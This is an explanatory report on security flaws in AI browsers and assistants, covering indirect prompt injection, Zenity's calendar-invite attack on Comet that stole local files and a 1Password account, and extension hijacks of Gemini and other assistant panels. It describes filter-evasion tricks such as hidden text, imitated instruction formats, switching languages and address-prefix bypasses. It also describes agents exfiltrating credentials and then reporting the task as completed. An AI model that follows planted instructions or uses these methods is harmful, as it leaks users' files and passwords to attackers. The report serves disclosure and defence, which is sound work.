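# Security flaws in AI browsers and AI summaries: exposed files, manipulated answers, and what they show about AI assistants in everyday software

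## How an AI assistant reads pages and files, and where its trust boundary lies

An AI assistant here means a language model built into a product, together with the software that feeds it content and carries out its commands. These assistants summarise web pages, answer questions about documents and draft email replies. Several browsers now include one: Gemini in Google's Chrome, Copilot in Microsoft's Edge, Leo in Brave, and the assistant in Perplexity's Comet. In an agentic browser, the assistant can also open pages, click and type for the user. It often does this while logged in to the user's accounts, and some assistants can read files on the user's disk.

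Since 2025, security researchers have disclosed flaws in these products. Some let outsiders obtain private mail, chats or files, and others let them alter the summaries users read. In many of the demonstrations, the user does nothing riskier than ask for a summary, and the attack works because of how the software handles that request.

### From the click to the answer

When a user clicks "summarise this page", the browser first turns the page into input for a language model. Products differ a great deal in how they do this, and Firefox has the simplest method. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) examined seven agentic browsers in January and February 2026 for *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, and in Firefox they could read the finished prompt in the chat window. It contained the page's title and text, each in its own pair of tags, and a request for a concise summary with headings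 and bullet points. It included no content from embedded frames (pages inside another page, such as advertisements) and no indication that the page had any.

Chrome can gather much more. Google builds it on the open-source project Chromium, whose *Annotated Page Content (APC)* describes a format for passing pages to other software. The browser makes a structured copy of the page from its layout tree, the internal record of what it has rendered. The copy includes text that the reader would have to scroll to, links with their destinations, form fields with their current values, and the position of each element. It also includes frames, each labelled with its origin, which is the scheme, host and port that together identify a site to the browser. It excludes scripts, and it excludes passwords unless the user has made them visible on the page. A related page-context format in Chromium's code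 also has fields for a screenshot and PDF data.

So the model's input can differ from what the user sees. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) warns that some of the content Gemini uses "might not be visible to you". *The Cognitive Firewall* (Lan and Kaul, 2026) says that the user sees rendered pixels while the model processes the page's source, so the model receives text at zero opacity that the user can't see. This isn't true of every product. When Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested for hidden page elements, Claude for Chrome (an extension from the AI company Anthropic) could read them and Gemini in Chrome did not. Using a copy of the layout tree should reduce the difference between what the model receives and what the user sees, but not eliminate it, because white text on a white background still counts as rendered.

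The page is only one part of the context, which is all the text and images the model receives when it produces an answer, whoever wrote them. Microsoft says that when a user asks for a summary, Edge can draw on the current page, its title, the user's open tabs, the browser history and the recent conversation. A setting called Context Clues turns this off. According to Google's *Use Gemini in Chrome*, Chrome shares the current tab with Gemini by default, and the user can add up to ten more. If a shared tab shows a Google Doc, Gemini may fetch the entire document from the user's Workspace account, including parts the tab has not loaded.

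An assistant's answers can also draw on older material. Near the end of their experiments, Roesner and Kohlbrenner asked Comet which animals "Alice", the invented person on their test pages, liked. Comet listed seven, citing past conversations and pages the researchers had visited.

A "page" can also be a file on the user's own computer. In its workplace guidance, Microsoft counts local PDFs, Word documents and other local files as page context when they are open in the active tab. A browser opens local files and folders through file:// addresses.

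The model usually runs on servers belonging to the browser vendor or another company, so the browser sends the context there and receives the answer. OpenAI's browser Atlas, for example, had an optional memory feature that summarised the user's browsing. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* explains that this happened on the company's servers, though users of macOS 26 could choose to have it done on their own device. OpenAI retired Atlas on 9 August 2026 and moved its agent functions to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension, according to *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*. Findings about Atlas therefore describe a retired product whose design is still in use.

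A language model only produces output, mostly text. That text has consequences because the surrounding software treats some of it as requests to run a tool, such as fetching a web address, clicking a button, searching the browsing history, or reading a file. The software adds the tool's result to the context and the model continues from there, so one request for a summary may go through this loop several times.

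The tools an assistant can use vary by product and change quickly. When Atlas launched, OpenAI said that its agent could not execute code or access local files (Axios, *What to know about Atlas, OpenAI's new web browser*, 2025). Claude for Chrome, by contrast, could run JavaScript inside a page when Roesner and Kohlbrenner asked it to. In the same tests, Copilot in Edge would not operate a web page. OODA Loop reported that by May 2026 Microsoft had a tool called "Browse with Copilot" that could do so.

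### One stream of text

According to Lan and Kaul, an AI assistant turns everything in its context, including the vendor's standing instructions, the user's request and the text of a web page, into tokens (the word fragments a language model takes as input). The model processes these tokens together as a single sequence, whereas conventional software keeps its code separate from the data it works on.

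The software can mark where the page begins and ends, as Firefox does with its tags. But tags are text too, and anyone who writes a web page can imitate them. Trail of Bits, a security company hired by Perplexity, tried this on Comet in April 2025, before its release. According to Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026), the assistant often acted on page text that imitated the format of a system instruction or a user message.

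Comet still separated page text from the user's instructions poorly after its release. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib reported in August 2025 that when a user asked for a summary of a page, Comet sent part of the page to the model without distinguishing it from the user's instructions. Both work for Brave, which was developing a competing assistant, so they had a commercial interest in the finding. They also published the steps of their demonstration, which makes the claim easier to judge.

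The resulting attack is called indirect prompt injection. Somebody plants instructions in a page, message or file, and an assistant that reads them may follow them as if the user had given them. The attack is "indirect" because the attacker never types into the chat. He only needs to write somewhere the assistant will read, such as a comment on a forum he does not control. Kai Greshake and colleagues formalised the attack in *Not What You've Signed Up For* in 2023, well before agentic browsers were common. Models do not follow every planted instruction, and controlled experiments have since measured how often they do and investigated why.

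This resembles cross-site scripting, an older problem in which an attacker gets text into a page that the browser runs as code. Developers learned to neutralise the few characters that mark code, which works because browsers parse pages by fixed rules. English has no characters that mark instructions, and the same sentence can either describe an instruction or give one.

### The bank and the hostile site

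Browsers have long used two protections to limit the risk of visiting untrusted sites. The browser sandbox keeps a page's code from reaching the user's device directly. The same-origin policy stops one site's code from reading another site's content.

Suppose a user has a bank's site open in one tab and a hostile site in another, and a script on the hostile page tries to read the account balance. The browser blocks it because the two pages have different origins. The script still cannot read the balance if the hostile page loads the bank's site in an embedded frame. This is a hard boundary, meaning that ordinary program code enforces it whatever any model decides. The wording on the hostile page makes no difference because the browser compares addresses and does not interpret text.

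An assistant that can read both tabs belongs to the browser, or to an extension with broad permissions, so the check on the hostile page's script never applies to it. When the user asks for a summary of the hostile page, the assistant may follow instructions planted there to copy the balance from the bank's tab into a form on the hostile page. It then moves data from one origin to the other using access that the user gave it, without any script crossing between them. Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that in such a design the same-origin policy is only as strong as the assistant's resistance to prompt injection.

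They add that many sensitive sites refuse to load in a frame inside another page, or do not recognise the user's login there, so a hostile page that embeds a bank will often get nothing worth stealing. They are more worried about a malicious advertisement in a frame that uses the assistant to read the page around it.

An assistant could be restricted to a single origin, and some products come close to this. Firefox's method leaves out all frames, even those from the same site. But an assistant restricted to one origin cannot compare two shops or copy a date from an email into a booking form, and such tasks are much of what vendors are selling.

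### Four zones and four crossings

A trust boundary is a point where data or commands pass between parties with different rights, and where software should check them. An ordinary browser has such a boundary between every pair of origins. For agentic browsers the most useful map comes from Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, published in January 2026, which divides the system into four zones:

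- the chat context, which covers the conversation and the assistant's software on the user's machine;
- third-party servers, chiefly those that run the model;
- browsing origins, where each site that the user visits is a zone of its own with its own private data;
- the external network, which includes hostile sites and documents.

Every tool moves data between zones. Trail of Bits sorts the dangerous movements into four kinds.

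| Crossing | Trail of Bits' label | Path | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted text in | INJECTION | External network to chat context | The assistant fetches a web page or opens a PDF |
| Private data in | CTX_IN | Browsing origins to chat context, and often on to third-party servers | The assistant reads the user's mailbox or history |
| Private data changed | REV_CTX_IN | Chat context to browsing origins | The assistant logs the user in to a site |
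| Data out | CTX_OUT | Chat context to external network | The assistant opens a web address or fills in a form |

The harm an attack can do depends on which crossings of the trust boundary it combines. In an invented example, a traveller asks an assistant to summarise a small guesthouse's web page, where a rival has posted a review containing instructions to report that the guesthouse has closed. If the model follows them, the summary is false and the traveller books elsewhere. This attack needs only one crossing, in which untrusted text reaches the model. The assistant uses no login and sends nothing from the traveller's computer to the rival.

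Next the rival wants the traveller's home address, which appears in a booking confirmation in the traveller's mail. Planted text can only get it if the assistant can both open the mailbox and send data somewhere the rival can see it. For example, the assistant might open a web address on the rival's site that contains the home address. Security researchers call this kind of transfer of private data to an attacker "exfiltration". If the browser keeps the assistant out of the mailbox, or stops it from contacting the rival's site by any route, the theft fails, though the planted text can still make the summary false.

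These conditions are easier to meet than they look. The conversation may already contain something private, so the attacker doesn't need the assistant to open the user's mailbox. Trail of Bits also got data out through address lookups and search queries, without any tool that could contact arbitrary sites. The company found that current agentic browsers automatically attach the user's cookies to the assistant's requests, so the assistant gets each page as the logged-in user would see it.

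Attackers can also do harm by changing private data. In one Trail of Bits demonstration, an assistant asked for a summary silently logged the user into an account that the attacker controlled. Anything the user then typed there, believing the account was their own, would go to the attacker. Trail of Bits withheld the product names because the affected vendors declined coordinated disclosure, so outsiders cannot check which products had which flaw. Its main proposal is to extend the same-origin policy to assistants, so that the origins already in the context would limit where the assistant may send requests.

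### Three kinds of fault

The map shows where data crossed the trust boundary, but not what went wrong there. The cases reported since 2025 involve three different faults, often together.

**An attacker's wording steers the model.** The software passes the correct text to the model, but that text contains instructions the attacker has worded so that the model is likely to follow them. In the Comet audit, Trail of Bits built pages that presented copying the user's mail as a routine check against abuse, and the assistant copied the mail.

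**The surrounding software fails.** A check in ordinary code is missing or wrong. For example, Chromium's page format labels each piece of content with its origin, but Chromium's developers leave each feature that uses the format responsible for acting on the labels. A feature that ignored them would mix an advertiser's text with a bank's. Such a fault can expose data even when the model has done exactly what the user asked.

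**The design gives the assistant more access than the task requires**, even when every component works as intended. Chaikin and Sahib ask why a browser should be able to open the user's email when its job is to summarise a Reddit discussion. Trail of Bits recommends the principle of least privilege, which means giving each component only the permissions it needs.

Sorting the faults matters because they need different repairs. A patch can fix a software fault permanently. Better training makes the model less likely to be persuaded but gives no guarantee. Narrower access limits the damage from both kinds of fault, but the user loses some function. The faults can be hard to tell apart from outside. Roesner and Kohlbrenner distinguish between what an assistant *cannot* do, because the software gives it no route, and what it *will not* do, because of the model's training. Firefox's omission of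 frames is clearly the first kind, since its prompt can be read. Atlas without its agent mode included frame content in some early summaries but in none of the later tests, which suggested to them that only the model's behaviour kept it out.

### What a proof of concept can establish

Much of the evidence consists of proofs of concept, in which a researcher demonstrates that a flaw can be exploited. A successful one shows that data could travel a particular path in the version and set-up tested, so any vendor claim that this path was closed was wrong.

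A demonstration does not show that the attack works often, or that anyone has used it on real victims. One of the Trail of Bits attacks on Comet relied on a fake system warning that contained three accidental spelling mistakes. When the testers corrected the spelling, the assistant identified the warning as fraudulent and ignored it. That result would have been hard to predict, and a small change to the model might reverse it. To learn how often an attack succeeds, researchers have to repeat it many times with many wordings.

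Failed injection attempts are weak evidence that a browser is safe. Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated data theft across origins on Atlas in its agent mode. On Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet, they found the same preconditions but no injection that worked. They do not call those products safe, because they tried only simple wording and a more determined attacker would try harder. OpenAI declined their report, saying it lacked a full end-to-end injection attack. That requirement is reasonable for judging whether users are in danger today, but too strict for judging the design. The weakness is the assistant's access to both origins, which remains in place while attackers look for wording that works.

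A vendor can show that a published attack no longer works while similar attacks still do. Perplexity first patched Comet two days after Brave reported the flaw in July 2025, but a retest the next day found the fix incomplete. The flaw appeared to be fixed by 13 August, and Chaikin and Sahib published their article a week later. They then added a note saying that further testing had shown Comet was still vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

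## Case report: a calendar invitation that made Comet read local files

In October 2025, two months after Brave's researchers reported that Comet still followed planted instructions, Zenity Labs told Perplexity that it could steal files from a Comet user's disk. *PerplexedBrowser*, which Zenity published in March 2026, describes how the researchers used a calendar invitation to copy the contents of a credentials file to a server they controlled.

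Zenity Labs is the research arm of Zenity, which sells security software for AI agents and announced in August that it had just raised another $125 million (Zenity, 2026). The company gains from alarming findings, but there is little doubt that the flaw existed. Zenity Labs published the text of its invitation and videos of the attack running, and it reports that Perplexity reproduced the flaw and rated it critical.

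Zenity classifies the attack as PleaseFix, its name for attacks that hijack an agent through content the agent is expected to read. The name is a play on ClickFix, a scam that uses a fake error message to persuade people to paste a harmful command into their own computers. The company later demonstrated PleaseFix attacks on five browsers.

Zenity also calls the attack "zero-click", meaning the victim never clicks on anything malicious. The victim does have to ask Comet to accept the meeting, a step some press accounts left out. Help Net Security's *The vulnerability that turns your AI agent against you* reported that the attack required no user interaction, and CyberScoop's *Researchers discover suite of agentic AI browser vulnerabilities* reported that the user only had to accept the invitation. Pressing the calendar's own "Yes" button would not have triggered the attack, because the planted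 text works only when an assistant reads it.

### Why a file:// address is usually harmless

If a user types the file:// address of a folder into an ordinary browser, the browser lists the folder's contents as links. This is safe because the user is already allowed to read those files and the browser only displays the list. A hostile site in another tab cannot read it because the two pages have different origins.

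Comet is built on Chromium and inherited this feature. Zenity's researchers opened a folder in Comet by hand and saw the usual listing. They then asked the assistant to open the folder, and it did, moving from folder to folder. This did not yet cross a trust boundary, because the researchers had asked to see their own files.

With an agent, though, neither of the two safeguards holds. The model picks the address, based on a context that may include a stranger's text. Comet's model also runs on Perplexity's servers. Zenity Labs' *Perplexity Comet*, a February 2026 study of the browser's internals, describes how an extension inside the browser receives commands from those servers, reads the page and sends back a simplified copy. A local file that the agent reads therefore leaves the computer before any attacker receives it, and the agent can then open a web address anywhere.

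An ordinary browser typically opens a file:// address only when the user deliberately goes to it. Comet's agent could also open one on its own, and Perplexity did not restrict this at first.

### From the invitation to the attacker's server

Zenity set up two Google accounts, one for an attacker and one for a victim. The attacker sent the victim a calendar invitation to a job interview, with a believable title, agenda, time and list of participants. The planted instructions were below these details, after a long run of blank lines. A person would have had to open the description and scroll down to see them, but Comet read the whole description.

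The user had asked Comet to accept the meeting, so Comet was allowed to read the event. But, as Brave had found with web pages, it did not reliably separate the user's request from other people's text. The planted text exploited this in two ways. Comet gives the model a copy of each page with reference numbers for links, buttons and text boxes. One part of the planted text imitated a button's entry in that copy, and another imitated the reminders in Comet's standing instructions, which Zenity had extracted. Trail of Bits had fooled Comet with the same sort of imitation before the browser's release. According to the planted text, the calendar's real button was broken, and accepting the meeting would involve opening links and files.

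The imitation button sent Comet to a website that Zenity controlled. Comet was allowed to open websites, and nothing checked whether the site fit the task, even though accepting an invitation in Google Calendar requires no other site. Comet opened the site in the background, so the victim still saw the calendar.

The instructions on that site continued in Hebrew, because Zenity had found that switching languages helped them get past Perplexity's filters. They presented the next steps as a treasure hunt and avoided words such as "password". The site also had a visible button, labelled as the way to accept the meeting, that led to a file:// address. Comet was allowed to open local folders for its user, and no code checked whether the address had come from the user or from a web page. This was the most important missing check, because without it, text on a website could control what the browser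 opened on the disk.

Comet went through the folders, found a file of dummy credentials that the researchers had left there, and read it. It had the same access to the disk as the user and did not have to ask permission before opening a file.

Finally, the instructions had Comet treat the file's contents as a code, put the code into a web address and open that address. Browsers send the whole address to the server when they open it, so Zenity's server received and logged the credentials. Comet could open any address, and nothing checked outgoing addresses for text from local files.

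In one run, Comet displayed a warning after it had sent the data. In another, which took place entirely in the background, it displayed no warning. A late warning cannot stop the theft, but a user who sees it can change the stolen passwords.

On the Trail of Bits map, the attack needed untrusted text and private data to enter the context, and data to leave it. A working check at any of these three points would have kept the credentials from reaching Zenity.

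### Intent collision, and how often it works

Zenity calls its technique "intent collision", which it defines as the agent merging a harmless user request with an attacker's instructions into a single plan, with no reliable way to tell them apart.

A crude injection is an instruction to forget the user's request and do something else, which a filter has a fair chance of spotting. Zenity's text left the request in place and gave false information about how to carry it out. If the usual button is broken, the agent has to use another, and if that one leads to a website, the agent has to follow the site's directions, so every step up to the theft seemed to be part of handling the meeting.

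Greshake and colleagues described the underlying fault in 2023, so intent collision is better understood as a way of wording an indirect prompt injection than as a new kind of flaw. The term is still useful for explaining why one natural defence is weak. A vendor might have the model check, before any risky step, whether the step serves the user's request, but in this case the attacker has already given the model an argument that it does.

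The researchers did not publish how many attempts they made or how often the attack worked. They sent invitations between two of their own accounts, tried various requests to Comet, saw where its defences held, and adjusted the invitation's text. They argue that an attacker can repeat this without limit until the text works for a wide range of ordinary requests, and can then use it on a real target in a single attempt. This is a reasonable assumption about a determined attacker, though they add that so much trial and error gives a vendor a chance to notice.

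The researchers attacked their own account, on a computer where they had placed the file for Comet to find. Zenity does not estimate how many Comet users let the assistant handle their invitations, or how many keep credentials in a plain file, and it reports no attack on real victims.

### The unlocked password manager

The second of Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* posts describes how an invitation of the same kind led Comet into 1Password, a password manager that keeps a user's logins in an encrypted vault and fills them in through a browser extension. In September 2025, 1Password announced that its extension was available in Comet and promised the same end-to-end encryption there as elsewhere (1Password, 2025). The partnership prompted Zenity to test the two products together.

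For the attack to work, the user again had to ask Comet to deal with the invitation, with the extension installed and unlocked. The extension also had to be set to sign the user in to 1Password's website automatically, which was the default. In Zenity's tests, it stayed unlocked for up to eight hours by default, so unlocking it once could leave a user exposed for most of a working day.

Comet opened the vault's website, and the extension signed it in. Comet then searched for a login, opened the entry, revealed the hidden password, and sent the username and password out in a web address. It returned to the calendar and reported that it had completed the task. The signed-in user could have taken each of these steps, but as with the files, nothing checked whether the user wanted them.

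Zenity then took over the whole account. To sign in to 1Password on a new device, a person needs both the account password and a Secret Key, a long code generated on the user's device. Comet opened the account settings and started a password change. The extension filled in the current password, and Comet set a new one that the attacker had chosen. 1Password then offered a recovery document containing the Secret Key, and Comet sent the key and the account's email address to the attacker.

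According to Zenity, multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at sign-in) would have kept the attacker out of the account even if they had the new password. Single sign-on, where an employer controls the login, would have blocked the password change. Neither would have stopped Comet from reading individual entries in the unlocked vault.

1Password did not accept that its product was at fault. Hall and Sen (2026), in *Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension*, call the problem an "ecosystem-level risk". They write that the attack breaks neither the encryption nor the vault's design and bypasses none of 1Password's controls, because the assistant can do only what a signed-in user could do. They add that the extension still fills a login only on a site that matches the saved address, has no command to export the whole vault,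 and cannot be used while locked. Hall and Sen do not name Perplexity, but Zenity put 1Password's position more pointedly in its press release, placing the root cause in how Perplexity's browser carries out tasks.

Their account is accurate, but it leaves out 1Password's role. Encryption protects a vault from someone who does not have the keys. An unlocked extension that signs in by itself gives whatever is operating the browser access to the vault, and 1Password had brought that extension to a browser marketed as one that software can operate. The lack of an export command also offers little protection once an attacker can sign in to the whole account.

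### What the companies changed

Perplexity and 1Password made six changes between them, and the changes differ in how much they depend on a model behaving well.

| Change | Company | Relies on a model's judgement | User must switch it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block on file:// addresses for the agent | Perplexity | No | No |
| Better detection of planted instructions | Perplexity | Yes | No |
| Stricter rule that the agent asks before sensitive actions | Perplexity | Yes | No |
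| List of sites where the agent may not act | Perplexity | No | Yes |
| Option to turn off automatic sign-in to the vault | 1Password | No | Yes |
| Confirmation before the extension fills in a login | 1Password | No | Yes |

Two of these involve asking the user. Perplexity's rule depends on the agent recognising that an action is sensitive, a judgement that planted text can influence, while 1Password's extension shows its own pop-up, which the agent cannot see. Zenity Labs considers the list of forbidden sites the strongest of Perplexity's measures for protecting the vault, since an entry for 1Password would have prevented the whole attack. But it objects that users must know about the danger before they will add that entry, and that 1Password's long unlock period and automatic sign-in are still the defaults.

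The file:// block does not depend on such knowledge. Perplexity put it in the extension that receives commands from its servers. According to Zenity Labs, the extension's code checks each address before the agent can go there. It blocks the browser's own settings and password pages, addresses that begin with file://, certain types of document, and sites that Perplexity or the user has listed. The code is supposed to block these requests whatever the model produces. The user can still open local files by hand.

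The first patch failed within days. Browsers accept the prefix "view-source:" before an address, which displays a page's code instead of the page. When Zenity's researchers put that prefix before a file:// address, the agent could move through the folders again, because the check only caught addresses that began with file://. Perplexity then blocked the longer form too, and Zenity confirmed in February 2026 that the fix worked. Jungco (2026), in *Perplexity AI Browser Flaw Could Let Calendar Invites Access Local Files*, reported that this second patch closed the path the researchers had demonstrated.

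It closed that path, but Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, a later overview, reports that the researchers got past the block a second time with another change to the form of the address. They reported this to Perplexity too, and the overview mentions no repair. The second bypass shows that Zenity was too confident when it published the attack in March and wrote that no prompt or situation could get the agent to a file:// address.

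### Whether the weakness is inherent

When Zenity announced its findings, its co-founder Michael Bargury said, "This is not a bug. It is an inherent vulnerability in agentic systems." His statement covers two separate claims, that outsiders can steer an agent through the content it reads and that a steered agent can access the user's files.

Bargury has a good case on steering. Perplexity's file:// block does not help Comet distinguish a user's request from a stranger's text, and it does not cover the ordinary web addresses used in the attack on 1Password. OpenAI, which would benefit from a solution, said in December 2025 that such flaws are "unlikely to ever" be fully solved in agentic browsers, CyberScoop reported.

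OpenAI built Atlas without access to the file system, according to Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* (August 2026), so an agentic browser can do without it. Bargury complained to The Register, in remarks relayed by Jungco, that Perplexity had not restricted the agent's access to the file system. In *PleaseFix*, a conference talk summary, Bargury (2026) describes Comet's file access and similar features in other browsers as "design choices, not vulnerabilities", which implies that vendors could choose differently.

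The two bypasses are weak evidence for the broad claim in Zenity's overview that, as long as an agent follows untrusted instructions, there is almost always another way to get the same result. Both exploited the same ordinary kind of programming mistake, one that long predates agents. The filter checked how an address was written, but the browser accepts more than one way of writing the address of the same file. A check made when the browser opens the file should not depend on how the address is written.

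The experiments on Atlas support Zenity's argument better. A limit in the code stopped the agent from completing a purchase. The researchers tried for a couple of days to break this limit and failed, but they still got an order placed by a route it did not cover.

How much hard boundaries help also depends on what the agent needs to do its job. Blocking Comet from local folders takes little away from users, who can open their own files, and most people could keep an agent out of their password vault without losing much. But an agent that accepts meetings has to read invitations from strangers, and one that answers mail has to read private messages and write to outsiders. Vendors can limit what these agents read and send, but they cannot block it entirely without removing the feature.

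## Case reports: local files exposed by faults in the software around the assistant

In the calendar attack on Comet, the researchers had to get the model to follow their instructions at each step, and they kept adjusting the wording until it did. Other researchers have reached users' files without manipulating a model, through faults in the ordinary code around the assistant: the panel that displays it, its file preview pane, and the small browser inside a coding tool. In most of these cases the model did what its user asked or took no part, so better resistance to planted instructions would have made no difference.

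### The Gemini panel in Chrome

Google's assistant in Chrome appears in a panel inside the browser window. The panel loads the Gemini web app, which anyone can also open in a tab. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the app has much more access in the panel than in a tab, where it can only do what any other website can. Chrome connects the app in the panel to functions that read local files, take screenshots and use the camera and microphone, so that the assistant can carry out complex tasks.

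The flaw lay in what Chrome let browser extensions do to that panel. An extension is a small program that a user adds to the browser, such as an ad blocker. Web pages have the fewest rights in a browser. Extensions have more, and can read and change pages if the user has given them permission. The browser itself has the most, and extensions may not control it or issue commands to one another.

A common permission, declarativeNetRequest, lets an extension change the traffic between the browser and websites. Ad blockers use it to stop requests for ads. The same permission also lets an extension alter the Gemini app in an ordinary tab and add its own code. Chrome allows this by design, because the Gemini app is a web page when it runs in a tab, and the user has agreed to let the extension change web pages. The added code may see the user's conversation with Gemini, but it can't read the disk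 or switch on the camera, because the page can't either.

Chrome also let extensions alter the copy in the panel. Clubic's *Des chercheurs ont réussi à détourner les fonctions IA de Chrome, Edge* reports that the researchers' extension weakened the app's protections and diverted one of the scripts the app loads, so that their own code ran in its place. That code then sent Chrome the commands that Gemini normally sends, and Chrome carried them out. Data passed from the disk to the panel, and from there to the researchers' code. Chrome should have stopped extensions from changing a page that had the browser's own powers.

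Unit 42 showed Google that an ordinary extension could use the panel to read local files and folders, take screenshots of any HTTPS site, and start the camera and microphone without asking the user. It could also put a phishing page in the panel, where users have good reason to trust what appears. The user only had to click the button to open Gemini.

Palo Alto Networks had something to gain from the finding, because it sells a browser that it advertises as a defence against this sort of attack. But Google reproduced the flaw and fixed it in early January 2026, so there is no real doubt that it existed. The US cybersecurity agency CISA gave the flaw, CVE-2026-0628, a severity score of 8.8. According to The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026), Gal Weizman, a researcher at the security company Forever Security, first described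 it publicly in March, under the name GlicJack.

### The malicious extension has to be there first

The attack works only if the victim has already installed the attacker's extension. That is a much bigger requirement than in the calendar case, where the attacker needed an email address and a user who let Comet handle invitations. Clubic stresses that attackers can't use it to compromise arbitrary internet users remotely, and nobody has reported its use against real victims.

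Security researchers have often dismissed attacks of this kind for that reason. Unit 42 gives two arguments for taking them more seriously now. The first is that malicious extensions do get installed. Attackers have placed a growing number of them in the official stores in recent years, and many people may install one before the store removes it. Criminals have also bought or hijacked legitimate extensions and then sent a harmful update to everyone who had them installed, so even a user who chose carefully can end up with a malicious extension.

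Unit 42 also argues that the Gemini panel gave malicious extensions a way to reach the disk and the camera. In a conventional browser, a malicious extension can do a lot of damage to web pages, but it can't reach either one unless the user agrees. Employers that had accepted some risk from extensions before 2025 therefore faced a greater risk from the same extensions once the panel arrived.

### One extension, five assistants

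In September 2026, Forever Security reported that the same idea worked on four more products: Comet, Microsoft Edge, Opera Neon (Opera's agentic browser) and Claude in Chrome (Anthropic's extension, called Claude for Chrome in earlier tests). The company named the technique BragJack.

Forever describes all five products as having a "brain", the model on the vendor's servers, and a "body", the privileged software in the browser that can look at pages, open files or click. The body accepts commands only from web pages that the vendor controls (for Chrome, the Gemini app). An extension can't send commands to the body directly, but it can change web pages, so Forever's extension took over a trusted page and sent commands from there. It needed two common permissions, one to alter pages and one to alter network traffic.

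The method of attack differed between products. Comet's agent accepted commands from several Perplexity addresses, including a test site with weaker protection than the main one. The test site normally redirected visitors to the main site, but Forever's extension blocked the redirect, added its own code to the test site and sent the agent instructions from there. Clubic reports that in the demonstration the agent opened the test account's mailbox, summarised the last five emails and sent the summary to another address.

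Claude in Chrome had a similar fault. According to the consulting firm Ankura (2026), the attackers' entry point was a marketing page that the extension trusted and that could send prompts to its side panel. A marketing page has no obvious need to do that once the user has set up the product.

Edge was harder to attack because Microsoft had sensibly divided its agent into a "Think" mode and a "Do" mode. Xakep's *Вредоносное расширение может перехватить контроль над ИИ-помощниками в Chromium-браузерах* (2026), an article in Russian, explains that Weizman found a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two nearly simultaneous events comes first. He could force a prompt on the assistant as it changed modes and then restore its ability to act.

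The Hacker News published Forever's own list of what each attack could do. These are its main entries:

| Product | Files on the disk | Camera and microphone | Screenshots | Browsing history | Control of the agent | CVE identifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | CVE-2026-0628 |
| Comet | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Edge | No | No | No | No | Yes | CVE-2026-55945 |
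| Opera Neon | No | No | No | No | Yes | None |
| Claude in Chrome | No | No | No | No | Yes | None |

Forever also lists all five attacks as needing no clicks, while The Hacker News writes of "a single click". Unit 42's account of the Chrome case probably explains the difference, since the user had to open the assistant but not click on anything malicious.

The evidence is strongest for Chrome and Edge, where the flaws have public identifiers and the vendors released fixes. The evidence for the other three cases comes from Forever, although Forever says that all five vendors paid it a reward, and Ankura writes that the vendors have patched the flaws. The Edge flaw received a severity score of only 4.2. Attacks that depend on timing usually score low, and this one gave access to neither files nor the camera.

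How much an attacker gains from controlling an agent depends on the permissions the extension already had. An extension allowed to alter every website can already read the user's webmail, so on websites the agent does little more than save the attacker some programming. An extension allowed to alter only the vendor's own pages gains much more, because through the agent it could act in every account where the user is logged in. A user might grant that limited permission to a tool for tidying up Gemini or Perplexity chats. Access to local files is a clear gain for both kinds of extension.

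### Forced prompts

Weizman calls the method "prompt forcing" to distinguish it from prompt injection, in which the attacker's text sits in a page or message that the assistant reads. In prompt forcing, the text arrives through the channel that carries the user's own requests, so the model has no sign that a stranger wrote it. A real user might well ask the assistant to summarise five emails and send the summary to an address.

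Vendors train their models to distrust text from web pages, and they also filter that text. Ankura points out that neither of these defences applies here, because the attack never reaches the model as untrusted content. A model might still refuse an obviously harmful request, but a competent attacker would avoid making one. Xakep adds that security software may have trouble spotting the attack, since the vendor's own component carries out the harmful actions and the extension contains little code that looks malicious.

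The fix has to be in the software that decides whose commands the browser accepts. For Comet, that could be as simple as a shorter list of trusted addresses. Conventional programs have faced this problem for decades, and fixing it doesn't require progress in language models.

### A preview pane with a size limit

The next case, which did not involve extensions, concerns the desktop version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. The app has a pane that shows files as the assistant works on them. Anthropic redesigned the app in April 2026, and the pane can now display files in HTML, the format of web pages, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Rebuilds Claude Code Desktop App Around Parallel Sessions* (2026). On 4 July the security company Noma Labs told Anthropic that a file in this pane could read the rest of the disk, a flaw Noma named SneakPeek.

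An HTML file can contain scripts, so displaying one can run a stranger's code unless something prevents it. Cybernews' *Claude Code's preview pane could leak your secrets* lists three protections that Anthropic had put in place. A Content Security Policy, a set of rules about what a page may load and run, blocked scripts. Origin isolation kept the page separate from other content. A request filter was meant to refuse attempts to read local files.

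The exposure depended on the size of the file, according to Cybersecurity360, an Italian trade publication. The app turned an HTML file smaller than 256 KB into a data: address, which holds the whole document inside the address, and attached the policy that blocked scripts. It saved a larger file to the disk as a temporary copy and opened that copy through a file:// address. The policy did not block scripts in that copy, and a page opened this way in the pane could read other local files.

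The request filter should still have stopped the theft. *SneakPeek* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the app turned the filter on only when the pane was showing a web application from a server on the developer's machine, so it was off for a plain file from the disk. MacRumors described the April version as handling HTML files "alongside local app servers", so Anthropic probably wrote the filter for local servers and did not extend it when the pane began to open files.

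Noma's demonstration began with a public repository containing source code, tests and a report on how much of the code the tests covered. Programmers see such reports all the time. The malicious script was inside the report, which was larger than 256 KB. According to Blanco, the researcher said that a 500 KB report looks normal because these files often contain a lot of styling and other extra material. The developer copied the repository and asked Claude to review the report. The pane displayed the report automatically, and the script ran, read files and sent their contents to a server the researchers controlled.

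The script could take private keys for servers, credentials for Amazon's cloud, tokens for GitHub and the software registry npm, and login tokens for Claude. Programmers tend to keep these in files with well-known names. With a few of these credentials, an attacker can get from one laptop into a company's code and servers. Anthropic rated the flaw's severity 8.7 out of 10 and, according to Noma, treated it as seriously as a flaw that lets an attacker run programs on the machine.

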